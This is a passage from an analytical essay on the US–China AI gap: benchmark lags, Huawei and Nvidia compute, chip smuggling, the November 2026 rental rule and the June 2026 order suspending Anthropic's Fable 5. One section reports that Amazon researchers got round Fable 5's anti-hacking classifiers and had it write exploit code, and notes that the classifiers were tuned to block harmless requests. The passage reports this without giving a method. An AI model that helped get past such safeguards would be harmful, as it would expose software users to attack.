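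That result depends on how fast efficiency improves. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still only triples, the return to research is about 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7 per cent a point, and the estimate of 9 per cent would exceed it. Other corrections have the opposite effect. Research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, and if many efficiency gains depend on larger training runs, researchers cannot produce them with ideas alone. Ho considers both corrections and leans towards thinking that the need for compute will prevent an explosive acceleration, but does not rule one out. The estimate of 9 per cent is also an average over a period when the models were becoming more useful, so the current figure could be higher.

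If the leader does cross the threshold, its capabilities would start to improve at an increasing rate while the follower's were still improving at the old one. If the follower crossed the same threshold seven months later and then went through the same stages, it would still be seven months behind. But each country would now make far more progress in seven months than before, so the difference in what they could do might become enormous. For Alperovitch's claim that such a gap "may never be closed" to hold, the leader would also have to use its advantage to hold the follower back, or progress would have to matter so much that arriving seven months late was as bad as never arriving.

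The lead in months could also grow without limit if money and compute reinforced each other. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which buy more chips, which make better models. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold. If this feedback kept American companies as a group growing faster than Chinese ones, R and the lag would rise every year. Chinese developers could respond with state funding, but money alone would not get them chips they are not allowed to buy.

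Several things would slow the acceleration. AI might improve only some parts of training, and the other parts would then limit the overall speed. Some improvements can only go so far. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Researchers might still have to choose which problems are worth working on, and new algorithms might need large experiments that take months to run, even if an AI can design them quickly. Models could also become much better at tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, but improve less at the work most of the economy depends on.

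A follower benefits from any of these delays, because they give ideas more time to spread. If the leader sold access to its best research models, the follower would benefit even more, since it could use them in its own laboratories or distil them. The leader could prevent both by keeping those models for itself, but it would lose the revenue that helps pay for its chips.

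## How large the lead is and what chip controls have done to it

Since 2023, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index has come from an American developer. Through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Estimates from 2026 range from five weeks to 11 months because they test different skills and because some measure the past gap while others project a future one.

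### Turning test scores into months

Most AI benchmarks from 2023 are now too easy, and a benchmark that separates the best models of 2026 would have been far too hard for those of 2023. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) therefore call it a mistake to judge all past models on one set of benchmarks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. In its usual form, the method predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

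score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The steeper the slope, the better the benchmark separates models of similar capability. A program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once, so Epoch AI can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

Analysts can measure the gap in months by finding when an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. According to Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 when it came out in December 2025, a level OpenAI's o3 had passed seven and a half months earlier. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

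US government testers put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind. Stanford University reported a difference of only 2.7 per cent in user ratings in March 2026. Both results can be right, because user ratings come from people picking the better of two answers, and on everyday questions a slightly older model often does just as well. If the ratings work like chess ratings and the leader has about 1,500 points, a 2.7 per cent lead means that users prefer its answer about 56 per cent of the time.

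Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall in performance at a record low of 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state-run newspaper China Daily gave a figure of about 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Percentages like these are easy to misread, because adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage gap without any change in the models. Converting them into a lead in months would also require knowing how fast the leader's score was rising.

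### Several measurements of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its scores on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then seven weeks old, on 30 of them, and the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12. Many people concluded that China had caught up, although 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agents and none tested long documents, hacking or biology. Scaling01 compared K3 with American models on two broader indexes, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a third.

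| Measure of Kimi K3 | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months | scaling01 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, when the weights became public | 95 days | Raschka |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, trend lines | 6.1 months | scaling01 |
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Still behind a seven-month-old American model | scaling01 |

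The first index gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which are K3's strengths. Scaling01 considers it a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general ability. Developers can also train models specifically for the skills that well-known public indexes measure.

Even the Epoch figure is imprecise. Scaling01 used early results to estimate K3's score at 155.5, with a 90 per cent interval from 153.9 to 158.2. Based on Epoch AI's scores for American models, K3 would be just under three months behind them at the top of that interval and about seven months behind at the bottom.

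Scaling01 also estimated when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The trend for China as a whole gave a date of March 2027, eleven months after the announcement. Moonshot's steeper trend gave late December 2026, and Z.ai's gave a date a few days later. The usual definition of a forward-looking gap suggests counting from K3's release instead, which makes the projected wait five to eight months.

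Moonshot seems to have matched Mythos Preview sooner than forecast. In early November it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which outscored Claude Fable 5 on the Progress Index. If Fable 5 is about as capable as Mythos Preview, as scaling01 estimates, Moonshot caught up about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos. But the Progress Index may rate Chinese models more favorably than Epoch's index does, so this doesn't prove the forecast wrong.

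It also doesn't mean that China could match Mythos at hacking, which was McGuire's concern when he predicted a similar delay. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on an Epoch AI index of hacking skills, was at the level closed models had reached six to seven months before.

### The gap in December 2026

On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best American models, according to Raschka. It scored 337 on the Progress Index, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights a month earlier, and it grew by 29 days because no better Chinese open-weight model came out in that time. A gap measured this way grows by a day each day until the follower releases a better model, so a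 figure taken on launch day will look unusually small.

Epoch AI's latest average puts open-weight models four months, or eight index points, behind closed ones since January 2026. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this is a reasonable proxy for the gap between the United States and China. It could overstate that gap, because Alibaba and other Chinese companies also have closed models. Open-weight models can also trail closed ones within the same country. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December, was 177 days behind the frontier, three months further back than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

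Whether Chinese models are catching up depends on the index. On Epoch's index, scaling01's trend lines for the US and China move apart. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It finds open models about 4.4 months behind, but their task length doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would reach the closed models' current level in about three months, which is shorter than the 4.4-month lag.

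### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these comparisons start from the day an American company releases a model, which can be long after the company starts using it. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01. The public got a model of similar strength, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. If the February version was as good as the later one, a Chinese model that matches Fable 5 will seem about three and a half months closer to Anthropic than it is.

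Chinese companies have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks American companies take longer to release a model after training it. American developers test more thoroughly for safety, which might add a month, and in mid-2026 they may have held back their strongest models because they were unsure what the law allowed. Scaling01 guessed in July that Anthropic had already finished training Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September.

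The right starting date for measuring the lead depends on the decision. A bank worried about Chinese hackers would count from the public release of an American model that could find its flaws, or from the date it got early access, because it needs to know how long it has had access to the model. To judge which country will build the next generation first, we would need the date when the company's researchers began using the model.

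### How much computing power each side has

Estimates of Chinese chip production start with memory, because Huawei has too little of it. A September 2026 report by Epoch AI added up the memory available to Huawei from each source and worked out how many chips it could supply in 2026:

| Chip | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory | 430,000 |
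| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Huawei's output is 1.5 million chips, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's are much more powerful, so Epoch AI converted both totals into Nvidia H100 equivalents, based on how many calculations each chip can do. Huawei's total is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei produces a little under 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, the figure is no more than 6 per cent. It may be lower in practice, because Nvidia's better software lets customers use more of each chip's capacity.

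Epoch AI's study is a better basis for the 4 per cent figure than the one McGuire offered nine months earlier, because Epoch AI tried to estimate what Huawei would actually make. In CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire made deliberately generous assumptions, including two million Huawei chips in 2026, to show that Huawei would still be far behind.

The estimate of 1 to 2 per cent that Feith quoted to the Senate comes from an October 2025 study by the think tank IFP. The study put Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, and American output at 6.89 million. Epoch's figure for Huawei is equivalent to about 350,000 B300s, more than double the top of IFP's range. Some of the difference may come from the Ascend 950PR, whose slower memory let Huawei build more chips than its supply of high-bandwidth memory would have allowed.

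The elevenfold advantage that Anthropic cites is a forecast of America's lead over China in total compute if Washington tightened its controls. It counts the chips that China has imported, so it is smaller than the 25-fold gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's output. (Epoch AI's Huawei report also contains an elevenfold gap, but in memory supplies in 2028.) A rough check suggests that Anthropic's figure is plausible. Epoch's work on smuggling implies that China had the equivalent of about 1.9 million H100s at the end of 2025, and Nvidia's output for 2026 alone is about 12 times that. American companies won't get all of Nvidia's chips, but they also own many older chips and buy from other designers.

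Satellite images provide a partial check on the Chinese side. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, counted the cooling units on the roofs of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They used the units' cooling capacity to calculate how much power the computers inside could use, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were there. They estimated that the campus had compute equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Only two of the other large Chinese sites they reviewed seemed likely to have as much compute or slightly more. SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone has more than half as much compute as China's estimated total at the end of 2025.

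### Chips that got around the controls

Researchers have to estimate chip smuggling from court cases, investigative reports and trade statistics. The range that Feith cited comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which found evidence of nearly 300,000 diverted or missing chips. That is close to the low end of the range, 290,000 H100 equivalents through 2025. The report assumes that much smuggling goes unnoticed, and its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's compute. CNAS (2025) gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. It estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 per cent of the training compute that China acquired that year.

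Trade statistics are a separate sign of possible smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis, found a larger mismatch further up the supply chain, where the server imports China reported from Taiwan were worth 75 times the exports Taiwan reported to China. This mismatch does not prove smuggling on its own, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia is therefore an import from Taiwan in China's figures and an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The figures also include ordinary servers, which the controls do not cover.

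SemiAnalysis's better evidence is the price of servers passing through Indonesia and Malaysia, which average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers. It concludes that many contained AI chips, and estimates the trade visible in public data at $11 billion or more in 2026. Drawing on private sources as well, it says that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China, over five times the capacity of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. Outsiders can check the trade statistics but not the 1.5 gigawatt figure, because SemiAnalysis sells its detailed data to subscribers.

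Individual smuggling cases are better documented but show less about how many chips reached China in total. In March 2026 federal prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over the alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through Malaysia. The case of Megaspeed, Nvidia's biggest partner in Southeast Asia, is less certain. Feith cites a December 2025 Bloomberg report that the company faced questions about smuggling to China. Megaspeed was in the news again in November 2026, when a scandal around Huang revived the debate over Chinese access to American chips, according to PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026).

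We know least about rented chips. Researchers can estimate how many chips China makes and buys, but cloud companies do not publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, they don't appear to share these figures with the US government either, if they track them at all. China could therefore have access to much more compute than it owns.

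### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Before November, a company could legally buy restricted chips for a Malaysian data centre and rent them to a Chinese customer. The new rule requires a licence if the seller knows the chips will go into a data centre outside the United States that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. ByteDance has used 36,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a data centre in Malaysia, which is far above that threshold.

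The rule is meant to block some obvious ways around the threshold, as Morrison Foerster explains. Officials will add up compute across data centres that share work over a network, so an operator cannot simply split a large job among small sites. A data centre that starts with local customers and later takes on Chinese ones will then need a licence. Operators that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

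The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, regardless of who will use them. American companies building data centres in those countries are exempt, though the exporter must report the sales. Like the AI Diffusion Rule it replaced, the rule therefore lets an American cloud company build where a local competitor must wait for a licence.

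Two gaps remain. The data-centre test depends on what the seller knows, so a customer that hides its Chinese parent company may pass it. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may also still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

The rule's early effects were on shipments. According to press reports collected by SemiAnalysis, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Super Micro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans on hold. All this happened within about two weeks, so the rule clearly changed what suppliers were willing to do. It is too early to look for an effect on Chinese models, because existing tenants can keep using their chips until February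 and models trained before then may come out months later. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November of a gap of up to nine months.

### Chinese chips in place of Nvidia's

Huawei is replacing Nvidia in much of the Chinese market. According to the research company IDC, Nvidia's share of data-centre AI chip sales there fell to 34 per cent in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28 per cent (TechNode, *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026). Chinese suppliers together have more than half the market, but developers still use Nvidia's chips to train their best models (Li, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, 2026). IDC's figure seems to conflict with Nvidia's statement that its Chinese share had fallen to zero, though IDC may have counted chips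 that reached Chinese buyers by other routes.

These shares show who is selling chips, but not how few chips there are. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). It was still likely to make fewer chips than customers wanted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. That weakens Sacks's case for selling Nvidia chips to China to take customers from Huawei.

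Huawei is also less self-sufficient than its sales suggest. The logic dies (the parts that do the calculations) in its leading chip of 2025 came from TSMC in Taiwan, and the memory came from South Korea. Going by Epoch AI's estimates, chips with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory will supply about two-fifths of the computing power Huawei produces in 2026. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year.

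China can replace some of what it loses to chip controls, but then something else tends to run short. In 2025 SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, would soon make enough logic dies that they would no longer hold Huawei back. Memory then became the main limit. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, as Chinese factories expand. Over the same period, the computing power that Nvidia gets from each gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. The two 2028 figures multiply to about 100, so Huawei would still produce only around 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia if it used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

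In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack layers of logic circuits, because SMIC cannot pack them as densely as TSMC can. Huawei intends to use stacking in its AI chips from 2030, but Nvidia reportedly plans to start in 2028. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

American Affairs (2026) is more optimistic about China. It argues that Chinese makers of chipmaking machines are rising and will dramatically affect the world's technology industry by the end of the decade. Both forecasts could come true, since new machines might reach factories in 2029 but have little effect on the number of AI chips until the early 2030s. That timing fits Amodei's expectation that China's chip industry would catch up over ten to fifteen years.

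### Why China did not take the H200

When the US government permitted H200 sales to China under licence in January 2026, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million of the chips. IFP calculated that these would provide about as much compute as OpenAI has. That was also roughly equal to all the compute in China at the end of 2025. By April, none had arrived, according to Feith. US licence conditions were partly responsible, but the Chinese government also discouraged the purchases.

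Beijing may have been protecting Huawei. Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's chips, so the government had to keep those chips out to guarantee Huawei's sales and make developers write software for Huawei's products. If so, Chinese leaders accepted weaker models in the short term to get a chip industry that Washington could not cut off later. They had good reason to, because the US had banned the much weaker H20 and then allowed it again within four months.

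The other possible explanation is that China turned down the H200 because it expected something better. Feith suggests that some officials may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, or may have known that Chinese companies were already getting better chips through smuggling, foreign purchases and rented data centres. In that case, China lost little by refusing the H200, and the refusal doesn't show how confident it is in Huawei.

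The orders for two million chips count against a third possibility, that China had enough chips, because companies do not usually order that many if they have no use for them. On the first reading, the sacrifice would have been fairly large. By the lag formula, doubling China's compute would shorten its lag by three to four months if effective compute grows tenfold a year. Supplying China might also have left American companies with fewer chips. IFP estimated that if memory makers could not expand production, every 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

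The November rule may help show which reading is right. If Beijing refused the H200 because its companies could rent Blackwells in Malaysia, it should become more willing to buy now that renting is harder. If it keeps refusing while its developers run short of compute, protecting Huawei was probably the main reason. Feith notes that some officials may have had one reason and some the other, so a partial change of policy would be hard to interpret.

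### Whether the controls caused the gap

We cannot observe how large the gap would have been if China had faced no chip controls. We also cannot use Epoch's record of the frontier to compare the gap before and after the controls, because the record starts with GPT-4 in March 2023, five months after the first controls.

The controls were also fairly loose for much of the period. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, most of them designed to fall just below the limits, while Huawei reportedly made only 200,000 of its 910B chips. The average gap of seven months is therefore weak evidence of what strict controls would do.

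The narrower gap in 2026 doesn't prove that the controls failed either, since other causes could have narrowed it even while the controls were slowing China down. Scaling01 found that the leading Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about the autumn of 2025. Distillation might explain this, or the Chinese developers might have improved faster because they were following a path that others had found. Scaling01 also picked the two fastest-growing Chinese companies, which makes Chinese progress look faster.

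Public statements by Chinese executives are more direct evidence. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have called limited access to advanced chips a major constraint. The statements are more believable because companies that want to impress customers usually avoid admitting weakness. But executives may also want to excuse a disappointing model or persuade their government to allow more imports, and American AI companies complain of shortages too. The statements show that Chinese companies would use more chips if they could get them, but not how much better their models would be.

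Smuggling is similarly limited as evidence. It shows that the controls restrict supply, because nobody pays smugglers for something that is freely available, but it also shows that the controls leak. The lag formula gives a rough idea of how much the leaks matter. If effective compute grows tenfold a year and smuggled chips are as useful as any others, then without the chips smuggled through 2025, China's lag would be about two months longer on Epoch's median estimate. The difference is one month on its lowest estimate and a little over four on its highest. Rented chips would add to this, but nobody knows by how much. So smuggling alone probably doesn't explain why the gap is months instead of years.

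Chip controls have had their clearest effects on China's chip industry. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and its densest process in mass production fits half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei has also made two design choices that a company with free access to foreign suppliers would have had little reason to make. When it switched from TSMC's dies to SMIC's, it cut the area of each from about 665 square millimetres to about 400. Epoch AI thinks it did so because too many of the large dies SMIC makes are defective. Huawei also gave its main chip of 2026 slower memory than the chip it replaced, probably because it could not get enough of the faster memory.

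Experts who look mainly at chips tend to think the controls have worked. Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, judged in 2025 that export restrictions had given the United States a commanding lead in important parts of the AI competition, though he was unsure the effect would last. Feith was more confident a year later, citing Huawei's growing lag behind Nvidia. But Huawei could fall further behind Nvidia while Chinese models stay a few months behind American ones, because Chinese developers also use smuggled, rented and legally imported American chips. The controls have probably lengthened the gap in models by some months, but the evidence is too weak to say whether by two or ten.

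For anyone considering a pause, how the gap would change if American developers slowed down may matter more than its current size. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer approach this by dividing China's capabilities into those it produces itself, with its own chips, researchers and data, and those it gets from the United States through routes such as smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. If most of China's progress depends on American models, it would slow when American progress did, and the United States could pause for longer. If most of it is home-grown, Chinese developers would keep advancing and close the gap.

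## What happened when access to models was restricted

Chinese developers can learn from an American model only if they can use it, and by 2026 American companies and officials had tried three ways of keeping the strongest models from some users. Companies released models only to chosen partners, and they refused customers because of the country their owners came from. In June 2026, the Commerce Department also ordered a company to shut out whole groups of people. That order lasted 18 days and angered American allies, but there is little evidence that it changed what customers bought.

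### Limits that Anthropic chose

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not sell it to the public. Because of the model's hacking skills, the company first gave it to organisations that could repair software flaws, through a programme called Project Glasswing. About 200 institutions in 15 countries got access, according to *US Imposes Unprecedented AI Export Ban*.

In May, Anthropic reported that Firefox's developers had fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025. McGuire wants a head start for roughly this kind of repair work. But this is a single example, chosen by the company that sells the model, and a browser maker with its own security team can act on a list of flaws faster than most hospitals can. Organisations outside the programme benefited only if they used software that a partner had repaired.

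Anthropic's other limit depends on who owns the customer. Since September 2025 it has refused to serve businesses that are more than half owned by companies from China or other countries where it does not sell, even if the business is in Singapore or London. Amodei said in February 2026 that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost several hundred million dollars in revenue. The rule does not affect Brazilian-owned or Japanese-owned customers, and they can read it before signing a contract. Its weakness is that Anthropic has to find out who really owns each customer.

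### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set them to block many harmless requests as well, so that a small gap in the classifiers would probably let through only harmless requests.

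Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and competes with it, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

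Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign person, abroad or in the United States, could use either version. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) noted that this requirement covered the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

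The ban on foreign employees was one reason to expect that the order would not last long. Up to 70 per cent of the technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Some of them are presumably American citizens, but AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* still compared keeping the order in force to telling Anthropic to stop developing models.

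Officials and Anthropic give conflicting accounts of the hours before the letter. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government's own security systems were stronger, which might take a few weeks. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes another official who described "begging them for hours to work with us". According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, Anthropic says it got a 90-minute ultimatum with no technical details and that nobody genuinely asked it to cooperate.

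Anthropic's main defence was that other models could do the same things. In its tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 identified the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. If that is right, foreign hackers cut off by the order could still get the same capabilities by downloading Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot. Anthropic had a lot at stake in these tests, but it says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government.

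The government may also have had reasons it did not state. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cites a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had got into Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company. A China-linked break-in would have been a good reason to check everyone who had access to Mythos, but a weaker reason to take Fable away from the public. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, adds two more theories. One is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission. The other is that the order continued a quarrel with the Pentagon, which began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

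Hoefer distinguishes two tests that a government could apply. It could restrict a model only if the model lets an adversary do something that no other available model can do, or it could restrict any model with a dangerous capability, even if other available models have it too. Anthropic's results weigh strongly against a restriction under the first test but are irrelevant under the second. The second test has a serious argument behind it, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, and officials who wait for proof may act too late. Applied consistently, though, it would also have covered GPT-5.5, which the order did not restrict.

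### How the order ended

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 without a licence. The exemption covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 stayed offline until the public regained access on 1 July, the day after the Commerce Department withdrew the whole order. DW reported that, around the same time, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

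Washington did gain some safeguards and commitments from Anthropic. The company trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also refuses ordinary programming requests more often. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, to tell officials quickly about serious misuse, and to set aside computing power for government research. Much of this built on cooperation that had begun long before June, so it is hard to say how much resulted from the order.

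The withdrawal left open whether using a model counts as exporting it. Export law traditionally covers things that move, such as a machine or a file, and the weights of Fable 5 never left Anthropic's servers. The Harvard Law Review argues that neither the statute nor the regulations establish that such use is an export, but Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the government's authority plausible. A later commerce secretary could therefore claim the same power, and foreign customers do not know how far it reaches. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the government for changing its position so often.

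### How allies, customers and rivals reacted

Britain asked for an exemption and the US government refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for the Trump administration, pointed out that the same government wanted to sell advanced chips to China (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). More than 170 technology executives signed an open letter warning that the order took away the best tools of the people who defend computer networks.

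At the G7 summit on 17 June, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said his country would not buy American models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that on the same day he was looking for a way to get those models into Europe through trusted partners. The two positions are consistent, because France wanted an alternative to the American models but did not have one as good. DW reported that Clemens Fuest, who heads Germany's ifo Institute, put Europe's share of the world's AI infrastructure at less than 5 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the United States. European leaders could promise to build more, but not in time to replace the American models that summer.

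The practical loss was small for most European users. AI Frontiers noted that most work in the European economy did not need Anthropic's best models, and that GPT-5.5 and other models were about as good as Fable 5 for many of the jobs people would have given it. The loss was greater for work that older models had failed at. One researcher told Ynet, in *US move to restrict Anthropic models turns AI race into geopolitical test*, that a day and a half with the model had advanced her work in ways that would otherwise have taken much longer.

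Analysts expected businesses to become more cautious. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank said companies could not rely on something that could be switched off. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, said that any export control encourages other suppliers, and that the fear of losing future models gave open-weight ones a big advantage. Both spoke four days after the order, when nobody knew how long it would last. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress predicted more modestly that much of the world would prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin".

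Shares in Zhipu, the Chinese company also called Z.ai, rose by as much as 48 per cent after it released GLM-5.2, according to the Washington Examiner's *America’s AI edge is trust. China is betting we’ll squander it* (2026). GLM-5.2 came out the day after the order, so the order cannot have caused its development. The order probably also did not cause the model that Rio de Janeiro's city government built on Alibaba's Qwen and published a day later. The share price is weak evidence of the order's effect too, because investors would have welcomed GLM-5.2's results even without the order. Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* reports that GLM-5.2 came within a percentage point of Claude Opus 4.8 on one test of agents at about a fifth of the cost.

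Anthropic had just filed to sell shares to the public, and the order hardly affected its prospects. Traders on a prediction market put the chance that it would announce the sale before November at 85 per cent, about the same as before. They apparently expected the ban to be short, which it was.

### Whether customers changed what they bought

The best public data come from OpenRouter, a service developers use to send requests to models from many companies. It publishes the number of tokens (small pieces of text) that each model handles. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026) found that closed models had 60 per cent of this traffic in March 2026 and open-weight models 40 per cent. By mid-June the shares had reversed. The order came on 12 June, so nearly all of the change happened before it.

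Some of the evidence against the order has the same problem. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that denial has eroded America's position, and cite Chinese models' 61 per cent share of usage among OpenRouter's top models. But Aigazine's *Chinese AI models account for 61% of OpenRouter token usage* had already reported that figure in April. It may reflect years of chip controls, but it can't show the effect of an order that came two months later.

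Chinese models kept gaining after the order. They took the top five places on OpenRouter in July (Minevich, 2026, *The AI 'death zone' is here*), and open-weight models had 69.1 per cent of the traffic by the end of August (Tunguz, 2026, *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*). That share rose about nine points in the eleven weeks after the order, compared with 20 points in the three months before it. The two counts do not cover exactly the same models, and Kimi K3 also arrived in July. Still, the shift seems to have slowed down, when it should have sped up if the order had driven many developers away.

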